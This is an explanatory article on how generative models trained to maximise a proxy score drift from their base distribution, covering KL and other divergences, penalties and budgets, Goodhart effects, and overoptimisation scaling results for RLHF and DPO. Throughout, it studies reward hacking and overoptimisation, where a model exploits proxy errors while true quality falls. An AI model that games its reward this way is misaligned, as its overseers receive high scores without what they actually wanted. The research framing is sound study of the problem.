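# Why generators that maximise an objective drift from their training distribution, and how divergence and density-ratio bounds limit the drift

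## Base distributions, objectives and density ratios

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new outputs of the same kind, such as texts, images or designs for molecules. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over whole outputs. A text generator gives every possible text a probability, usually a tiny one, and running it means drawing one text at random according to those probabilities. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) accordingly defines a language model as a distribution over all finite strings of symbols. Image and molecule generators work differently inside. The flow models in *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) gradually transform a sample from a simple source distribution into a finished output. The result is still a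 distribution over outputs, which training brings close to the distribution of the data.

Developers usually want a generator's outputs to do more than resemble its training data. A chemist wants stable molecules, and a company that sells an assistant wants helpful replies. Developers therefore train the model further, or select among its outputs, to favour those that score well on some objective. Both methods shift the output distribution away from the learned one, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit the shift.

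The distribution before the push is the base distribution, p₀, and the distribution after it is the generator, π. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, they are usually called the "reference policy" and the "policy". *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that p₀ for a chat assistant is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example replies, rather than the raw distribution of text on the internet. Both distributions depend on the user's prompt, which the formulas below omit.

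### What the score measures

Developers can seldom maximise the true objective, which is what they actually want, because nobody can compute it. Instead, they maximise a proxy objective, a score that approximates it. For example, a call-centre manager wants callers' problems solved but has no good measure of that, so she pays staff more for shorter calls. Among people who are simply doing their jobs, short calls may be a decent sign of competence, since someone who knows the system fixes faults quickly. Once pay depends on call length, staff can earn the most by hanging up without solving the problem.

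According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the true objective under some base distribution of behaviour, but optimising the proxy can break the correlation between the two.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of replies that people preferred. The training objective usually includes a term that keeps the model close to the base distribution.

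A reward model is a second model, fitted to those human comparisons, that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. RLHF maximises that number, so the reward model is the proxy objective.

The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to relate people's comparisons to numerical rewards. It sets the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the "gold" reward as the unobserved quantity behind people's preferences, and the proxy as an estimate of it from a finite number of comparisons. Experimenters need a gold reward they can observe, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the score of a separate reward model in place of the true objective.

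### The density ratio

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a question: a plain one, a hedged one and a confident one. Under the base distribution, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training against a reward model that gives confident replies higher scores changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

The density ratio of an output is w(x) = π(x)/p₀(x), the factor by which training has made it likelier. Here the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4. (The word "density" comes from continuous outputs such as images, where one divides probability densities.)

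The ratios, weighted by the base probabilities, always average 1. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. If some outputs become more likely, others must therefore become less likely, but a rare output can become many times more likely while the common ones lose little probability. The ratio for an output x can be at most 1/p₀(x), which is 10 for the confident reply and would be a million for a reply that the base model gives one time in a million. If the generator produces an output to which the base model gives zero probability, the ratio is infinite.

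### Five readings of the same ratios

A list of ratios is unwieldy, and for real models it is endless, so researchers compress it into a single number. Most of the numbers in use are f-divergences:

D_f(π‖p₀) = average under p₀ of f(w), where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

The divergence applies f to each output's ratio and averages the results, weighted by the base's probabilities. Because f is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, this average cannot be negative. If f is strictly convex at w = 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Sason and Verdú (2015) set out these properties in *f-Divergence Inequalities*. They also point out that f is not unique, since adding a multiple of (w − 1) to it only adds a term that averages to zero.

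The table gives four f-divergences and the maximum ratio, which is not an average. The last column is for a second case with a much rarer third reply, where the base probabilities are 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001 and the generator's are 0.59, 0.399 and 0.011.

| Measure | How to compute it | f(w) | Three replies | Rare third reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, KL(π‖p₀) | average of ln w under π | w ln w | 0.347 | 0.016 |
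| KL in the other direction, KL(p₀‖π) | average of −ln w under p₀ | −ln w | 0.277 | 0.008 |
| Chi-squared divergence | average of (w − 1)² under p₀ | (w − 1)² | 1.05 | 0.100 |
| Total variation | half the average size of w − 1 under p₀ | half the absolute value of w − 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Maximum ratio | the largest w | none | 4 | 11 |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the standard choice in RLHF. It is large when the generator puts a lot of probability where the base put little. For the three replies, it is 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.4 ln 4 = 0.347 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

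The other direction, KL(p₀‖π), grows large when the generator stops producing outputs that the base produced. If training removed the plain reply and left probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, KL(π‖p₀) would be 1.36 nats and KL(p₀‖π) would be infinite. Papers use the name "reverse" KL differently. Wu and colleagues use it for KL(π‖p₀), as does much of the RLHF literature. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses it for KL(p₀‖π). "KL divergence" alone normally means KL(π‖p₀).

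The same paper also tested whether the direction of the KL penalty matters. In training runs on models with 8 billion parameters, the curves of reward against divergence were similar whichever direction the penalty used. The paper speculates that this is because the runs stayed at low divergence, where KL(π‖p₀) and KL(p₀‖π) nearly coincide, and that the two might differ more in long runs. In the rare-reply case, however, both KL values are tiny but one is about twice the other, because a single ratio is far from 1.

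Squaring makes the chi-squared divergence much more sensitive to large ratios, and the confident reply contributes 0.9 of the total of 1.05. Total variation is the least sensitive of the five and the easiest to picture, because its value of 0.30 is the amount of probability that moved. Some authors, including Sason and Verdú, leave out the factor of one half and would report 0.60.

An ordering connects three of the measures. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat them as members of one family whose values never fall as its parameter, the order, rises. KL has order 1, ln(1 + chi-squared) has order 2 and the logarithm of the maximum ratio has order infinity. Hence

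KL(π‖p₀) ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) ≤ ln(maximum ratio).

The values for the three replies are 0.347, 0.718 and 1.386. A limit on the maximum ratio therefore limits the other two as well, but a limit on the other two does not guarantee a limit on the maximum ratio. In the last column of the table, all four averages are at least ten times smaller than in the first example, yet one reply has become eleven times more likely.

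### A price or a budget

A developer can use a divergence in two ways. A penalty charges for it:

maximise (average proxy score under π) − λ × D(π‖p₀).

A constraint sets a divergence budget K and charges nothing inside it:

maximise (average proxy score under π), subject to D(π‖p₀) ≤ K.

Suppose the proxy gives the confident reply 1 point and the others 0. The average score is then 0.1 under the base and 0.4 under the trained generator, a gain of 0.3 for a divergence of 0.347 nats. With a penalty of λ = 1 per nat, the penalty of 0.347 exceeds the gain, so the developer would do better to keep the base. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is only about 0.174, so the change is worthwhile. A limit of 0.5 nats would allow the change, but a limit of 0.2 nats would rule it out regardless of the gain in score.

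Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the move clearly worthwhile at λ = 1 but does not change whether it falls within the budgets. The weight on a penalty therefore means little without knowing the scale of the scores.

The two forms are still closely related. A generator that solves the penalised problem also has the highest proxy score of any generator with the same divergence or less, since a better one would have won under the penalty too. A developer who sets the penalty coefficient finds out only afterwards how much the generator drifts. RLHF in practice mostly uses the penalty, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the budget. That budget limits the average divergence over prompts, so with two equally common prompts and a budget of 5 nats, a generator may have a divergence of 0 on one and 10 on the other. A ratio cap, w ≤ 1/q, applies to every output and so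 doesn't allow such averaging. The shape of the optimal generator depends heavily on which constraint the developer picks.

### From tokens to whole texts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the probability of stopping at the end. The density ratio of a text is therefore the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound. If the probability of every token in a 500-token reply rises by a factor of 1.01, the probability of the reply rises by a factor of about 145.

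Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which gives KL divergence a convenient property that Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use:

KL of the whole text = sum over positions t of the expected KL between the two next-token distributions at t.

The expectation is over the openings that the generator writes, rather than those the base would write. If training has led the generator to write strange openings, the sum includes how it behaves after them. This also complicates training, because changing one token's distribution changes which contexts come later, and therefore the later terms.

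A reported divergence is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per token or per text. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens. Training code can apply the divergence penalty at every token or once for the finished reply, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes both views of the problem.

Chi-squared divergence does not add up like this. For tokens drawn independently, the results of van Erven and Harremoës imply that 1 + chi-squared multiplies across tokens, so a chi-squared of 0.1 per token becomes roughly 13,800 after 100 tokens. Real tokens depend on one another, but this example suggests how quickly chi-squared can grow with length.

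Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling texts from the generator and averaging the log-ratios. These estimates are noisy. In the three-reply example, a single draw has a 30% chance of giving ln 0.5 = −0.69, even though the KL divergence cannot be negative. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact next-token divergence at every position of each sampled text and summing the results. They prove that the variance of this estimator is never higher than that of the simple average.

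### Drift, lost fidelity and failure

All five measures capture only drift, the movement of the generator away from the base. They don't depend on whether the confident reply is any good. Training has improved the model if that reply is right and the plain one wrong, and has made it worse if the reply is a bluff, but the measures are the same in both cases. They also ignore how similar outputs are to each other. De Santi and colleagues criticise KL because it cannot use the geometry of the output space even where that geometry is known. For text, this means that shifting probability from a reply to its paraphrase can raise KL as much as shifting it to a falsehood.

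Loss of fidelity means losing a property of the base that someone wanted to keep, such as a skill or the variety of its answers. It can happen even when training succeeds. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks.

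Drift can predict such losses well. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that forgetting of old tasks tracked KL(p₀‖π) with an R² of 0.96. They measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, which makes the fit more surprising. This is still a correlation across their training runs, and a model could in principle drift far without losing anything its users care about.

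Failure on the true objective is a separate matter, and the literature has two thresholds for it. Overoptimisation begins when the proxy score keeps rising but the true objective starts to fall. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a stricter test for "reward hacking", which requires the true reward to fall below that of the base model. If a base model scores 50 on the true objective, and training raises this to 70 before further training lowers it to 60 while the proxy score keeps rising, the model is overoptimised. It does not meet the stricter test, because it still scores higher than the base model.

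## Why optimising an objective moves a generator away from its data

Training a base model to raise its average score changes much of its behaviour, even though the model already produces some outputs that score well. Several separate mechanisms cause this, and some of them operate even when the score is accurate and the training works perfectly.

### The maximum is a single output

A generator's average score is the sum of π(x) × s(x) over every output x, where π(x) is the probability of that output and s(x) is its proxy score. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from an output that scores 0.5 to one that scores 1 adds 0.005 to the average, however much probability the better output already has. The average therefore keeps rising as probability moves to the highest-scoring output, until that output has all of it. If no other output ties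 with it, the distribution that maximises the average is a point mass, which produces the same output every time.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, conclude that plain reward maximisation "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse". The argument applies to images as well as text. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that as the weight on the KL penalty goes to zero, the optimal image generator approaches a point mass, provided that a single image has the top score and the base model can produce it.

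This happens even if the score has no errors. With a perfect measure of poem quality, a generator could still maximise its average score by always producing the same top-scoring poem. The average also has no term for how typical an output is of the data. If the confident reply from the earlier example scores 1 and the other two score 0, the optimum is to give the confident reply every time, even if its base probability were one in a million instead of 0.1.

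The conclusion is weaker when answers tie. If a thousand answers all score 1, any distribution over them is optimal, including a varied one. But a higher average score still lowers the maximum possible variety. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for scores of 0 or 1, measuring variety by entropy (the average of −ln π(x) under π). Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible answers are correct. A generator that picks evenly among all 1,000 is right 10% of the time and has an entropy of 6.91 nats. If it is right 90% of the time, its entropy can be at most 5.15 nats, and at 100%, at most 4.61. The actual entropy may be far lower, since a generator that always gives the same correct answer is also right 100% of the time.

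### The path that training follows

Developers usually stop training well before the objective reaches its maximum, so the path the generator takes also matters. This path is simple for natural policy gradient, an idealised training method, in its tabular form, which stores a separate adjustable number for every output instead of using a neural network. Each update multiplies the probability of every output x by exp(η × s(x)), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the rule in this form and credits it to Kakade (2001).

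Repeated updates multiply together. If t is the sum of all the step sizes so far, then

π_t(x) = p₀(x) × exp(t × s(x)) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log of the density ratio is therefore t × s(x) − ln Z_t. Between any two outputs, the gap in log-ratio is t times the gap in score, and it widens at a constant rate for as long as training continues.

The table shows this path for three replies with proxy scores of 0 (plain), 0.5 (hedged) and 1 (confident). The last column uses a true objective, under which the replies score 0, 1 and 0.2, so the proxy overrates the confident reply.

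| t | Plain | Hedged | Confident | Average proxy score | KL from base (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.02 | 0.24 |

The hedged reply gains probability at first and then loses it, although its score never changes. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), a reply is less likely than it was under the base exactly when its score is below ln Z_t / t. That threshold starts at the base's average score, here 0.25, and rises towards the top score, eventually passing the score of every reply except the best.

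*BRAT* (2026) shows that, along this path, the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current generator, and the KL divergence rises at t times that rate. The divergence therefore grows by t nats per point of average score, so early gains add less divergence than later ones. In the table, the first 0.13 of score adds 0.07 nats, while the last 0.18 adds 0.96.

This rate explains why stopping early acts like a penalty. A developer who applies a penalty of λ per nat would want to stop once another point of score adds 1/λ nats of divergence, which happens at t = 1/λ. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the unpenalised generator at time t is exactly the optimum of the objective with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, even for problems with many successive decisions.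 The generator in the t = 4 row is therefore the best possible under a penalty of 0.25 per nat. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observed that explicit KL penalties often made little difference in practice, compared with stopping when the divergence reached a chosen threshold.

Müller and Cayci show that when several outputs tie for the top score, the path ends at the optimum closest to the base in KL divergence. If the score only marks answers right or wrong, that optimum is the base distribution restricted to the right answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

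Real training does not follow this path exactly. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out that an ordinary gradient step on a model's logits, the raw numbers from which it computes probabilities, raises an output's logit in proportion to π(x) × (s(x) − the average score). A rare but excellent output therefore gains probability more slowly than in the table, and the more common of two equally good outputs becomes increasingly likely relative to the other.

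### What a gain must cost

A short argument limits the gain for every training method at once. It starts from an inequality that holds for any function g of the output, as long as the averages exist:

average of g under π ≤ KL(π‖p₀) + ln(average of e^g under p₀).

The right side exceeds the left by exactly the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to p₀ × e^g, and a KL divergence is never negative.

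Let g be t × (s − m), where m is the average score under the base and t is any positive number. The left side is then t times the gain in average score. To control the last term, the argument needs a premise about the base, which is that its scores are sub-Gaussian with scale σ. This means that ln(average of e^(t(s − m)) under p₀) is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Roughly, extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the divergence is at most K, dividing by t gives

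gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, including the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Substituting it gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this proof. With a divergence of 8 nats, the largest possible gain is σ√16, or four standard deviations. A gain of eight standard deviations would take 32 nats. The bound also sets a minimum divergence for a given gain, so a generator whose average score is four standard deviations above the base's must have diverged by at least 8 nats.

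According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), no algorithm can exceed this ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on how the scores are distributed under the base. When the scores are exactly Gaussian, the exponential path reaches it. At time t the average has risen by tσ² and the divergence is t²σ²/2, so the two sides of the bound are equal.

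The thin-tail assumption may not hold, however, because reward models usually return unbounded scores. For one class of heavier-tailed scores, Mroueh gives a ceiling of σ√(2K) + cK, where c is larger for heavier tails. The optimiser can gain more per nat when the base occasionally produces outputs with exceptional scores, but this helps only if those scores are right.

### Selection favours errors

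The ceiling applies to whatever score the developer maximises. If that score is a proxy for the true objective, how much of the gain carries over depends on the proxy's errors, and selecting for high scores tends to favour outputs whose scores are too high.

Suppose that an output's proxy score is its true value plus an error. Suppose also that, across the base's outputs, the value and the error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and that the error averages zero, so the proxy is unbiased there. A high score can still come from a high true value or a positive error, and with equal variances the two contribute equally on average. An output that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than usual and overrated by 2 points. The same split holds for any generator that selects outputs by their proxy score alone, so half of its apparent gain is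 error.

If the budget is 8 nats, the true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, the proxy score can rise by 5.66 points while the true objective rises by 2.83. Optimising the true objective directly could have raised it by 4. For other variances, the fraction of the proxy's gain that is also a gain in the true objective is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the proxy.

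Goodhart's law is the general name for such effects. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states it in its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In the Gaussian example, the proxy exaggerates the progress, but the true objective keeps rising, so overoptimisation never begins. In the table of three replies, the true average rises from 0.32 to 0.45 and then falls to 0.24, below where it started. Along the exponential path, the true average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy score and the true value under the current generator. Under the base, this covariance is positive because both objectives rank the plain reply last. Once the plain reply has almost disappeared, the covariance depends mainly on the hedged and confident replies. The proxy ranks those two in the wrong order, so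 the covariance turns negative. A developer who measured the correlation only on the base's outputs would not detect this change.

Mroueh derives a similar loss by assuming that the proxy overestimates the true objective more as the generator moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on. This assumption subtracts a term proportional to a divergence from the upper bound on the true objective. Heavy-tailed errors can also cause the true objective to decline, and experiments have measured such declines in trained models.

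More preference data raises the limit on true reward only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* analyses a model in which every possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons. The gain in true reward cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), whatever the divergence budget and however the developer fits the reward model. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is about 4.2 standard deviations, the same as the limit for a divergence budget of 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7.

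### How much a fixed objective has to specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain for a very capable optimiser to maximise it safely. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes. An agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

They compare this agent with two uninformed baselines. One is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little damage. The other is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit it. The designer picks a safety threshold V† between the values of these two baselines, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. If the agent is to reach the threshold,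 the proxy must satisfy

bits about the true objective ≥ (1/a) × KL(V†‖v).

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The number v is the average true value from maximising the best uninformed objective, plus half a standard deviation. The last factor is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

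The factor 1/a arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable in the environment. If each safe outcome is attainable one time in a million, the proxy has to pick out about a million of them for one to be attainable. The KL factor is related to the information needed to pick out each one. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two replies provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

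That is a lot of data, but a large company could collect it. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software. Specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

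It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that learning one blackout is bad gives no information about a blackout that lasted a second longer. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, with the same reward within a group and independent rewards between groups. The formula has the same form, but a becomes the chance of reaching some member of a group.

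How much this relaxation helps depends on the groups. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, and the agent's actions have deterministic results, then reaching some member of a group is no easier than reaching a particular one, and the bound stays as large as before. Marklund and colleagues expect similar outcomes to be nearly equally attainable, and they describe this case as an extreme form of that. But if people's preferences divide outcomes into a few broad groups, such as "the power grid runs" and "the power grid fails", a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of each group, and the factor 1/a would be close to 1.

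The last theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that maximises λ × (expected proxy score) minus the KL divergence from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. For any limit on the number of bits, however low, there is some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero for which the agent beats the uninformed baseline on the true objective. The only condition is that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value.

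The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. As λ rises from zero, the true value at first increases at a rate proportional to the variance of true value across the mixture. This initial increase occurs even when the proxy is mostly noise. A designer cannot use the theorem to work out how large a λ is safe for her actual proxy, or how much she would gain.

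### Movement that earns nothing

The bound σ√(2K) implies a minimum divergence for a given gain, but training can easily produce more. For a score that marks answers right or wrong, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into parts. One part depends only on how often the generator is right, and it is the only part linked to the score. The others measure how much the mix of right answers and the mix of wrong answers have changed, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

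Suppose the base solves a problem 20% of the time, using ten correct solutions equally often, and training raises the success rate to 80% without changing the mix of wrong answers. The score is then 0.8 regardless of how often each correct solution appears. If the ten solutions stay equally common, each becomes 4 times as likely as before, and the divergence is 0.83 nats. If only one of them remains, it becomes 40 times as likely, and the divergence is 2.67 nats.

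On the idealised path, the ten solutions would keep their proportions, but ordinary gradient steps favour those that are already more common. Chance adds to the imbalance, because a correct solution missing from a batch of samples gets no direct reinforcement from it. Neural networks also share parameters across outputs, so making one text more likely changes the probabilities of many others. A penalty on the full divergence pulls the mix of solutions back towards the base's proportions, which a penalty on the success rate alone would not do.

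Researchers have seen this narrowing in practice. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews studies in which training on checkable answers improved the success rate on the first attempt but could lower it over many attempts, because the models used fewer of the correct solutions. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how this decline over many attempts grows as training proceeds.

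### Is drift a problem if the objective is right?

For some tasks, a generator that drifts towards high scores has improved, because the objective measures what the designer wants. Someone who wants the sum of two numbers needs one right answer, and loses nothing if the model always words it the same way.

Even if an objective scores every output correctly, a score for individual outputs cannot reward variety, which is a property of the whole distribution. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that measures of individual outputs fail to reveal collapse into repeated outputs, because each repeated output is good by those measures. Even a measure of variety can miss this collapse. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) examines image generators in which the entropy of the sampling steps stays constant, because a fixed noise schedule sets it, while the finished images grow more alike.

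Losing variety can also make a generator miss correct answers. Liu models a generator as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. Suppose that algebra solves 70% of problems, drawing a diagram solves the other 30%, and the base generator uses each half the time. It then has a 50% chance of solving any problem on the first attempt, and a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If training raises the use of algebra to 90%, the average first-attempt rate rises to 66%, but the average chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to about 90%. Training improved the score, which was accurate throughout but did not include the value of a second method.

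Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, every increase in the average first-attempt success rate lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Forbidding such losses would therefore also prevent the gain. The proof applies to a simplified model, which Liu checked on generated examples. It doesn't establish how often the skills of real language models meet this condition.

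The defender is right in some cases under the same model. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting towards it does not reduce success on any of them. A shift can also be harmless when the strategy is not the best on every problem. In one of Liu's examples, a generator uses two specialist strategies 60% and 40% of the time, and its success rates on three problems are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50. A generalist strategy achieves 0.96, 0.96 and 1. Switching to it entirely raises the average by 0.17 without lowering any of the three rates, although each specialist beats the generalist on one problem.

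Under idealised training, losses also disappear if every problem has its own generator, because improving one cannot then affect another. A language model, however, uses the same parameters for all its tasks, including those that no training prompt covers. If the objective scores only code, a model that can no longer produce French can score as high as one that still can.

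## Measured quality as the divergence from the base grows

The ceiling σ√(2K) limits how far a score can rise for a given divergence, but it doesn't predict where the true objective starts to fall. To find that point, researchers optimise a generator against a proxy and have a better judge score its outputs at each stage. The main obstacle is that neighbouring stages differ so little that people would have to compare a huge number of outputs to tell the stages apart.

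### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the reply it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score, measured in standard deviations from the base's average.

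The study used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and its KL divergence from the base model can be calculated from n. The reinforcement learning used PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the model in small steps, without a KL penalty in the main runs.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

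best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α controls the early rise and β the later decline. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

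With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n is d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, so the gold score peaks at 1.25, where the divergence is d² = 6.25 nats.

| d | KL (nats) | Samples n, roughly | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
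| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping early lowers the gold score only slightly. The score at 150 samples is 0.05 below the peak, and continuing to 22,000 samples gives the same score as stopping at 150 but takes far more computation.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at ln d = α/β − 1, so the position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 the peak is at 55 nats, but lowering β to 0.15 moves it to about 400 nats. A small error in the fit can therefore make a prediction of when to stop badly wrong.

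Larger proxies did better, and β fell smoothly under both methods as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to proxies failing on outputs unlike their training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward length because longer answers were better in its training examples, and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients did not fit a simple formula. Making four passes over a dataset instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

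Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less.

The researchers also varied the KL penalty. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence. In this experiment the penalty therefore worked like early stopping, roughly as the idealised training path predicts. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model, so even the runs without a penalty were partly constrained.

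They also suggest collecting fresh labels during training. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new proxy for each, their formula gives an extra gold score of βd ln k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

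Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on people's comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the best generator π(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ), where p₀ is the base distribution and r is the reward. Rearranging gives the reward as λ ln(π(x)/p₀(x)), plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a prompt. DPO adjusts the generator until this implicit reward predicts which replies people preferred.

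Such a generator has no separate proxy to exploit, and its training produces no new replies that a proxy could score wrongly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

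As the penalty weakened and the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then declined as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO, which trains the model towards a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected replies.

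The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d = √KL, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the claim that win rate rises and then falls as d grows, but we can't use them to choose between the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that quality declines because the DPO loss doesn't limit the probability of replies missing from the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the base gives each the same probability. The dataset contains two comparisons, one preferring reply A to reply B and the other preferring B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is lowest whenever the two are equally likely. A generator that gives each of them 50% achieves this, and so does one that gives each 0.1% and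 gives 99.8% to the third reply, which is in neither comparison. When the researchers trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison, it moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

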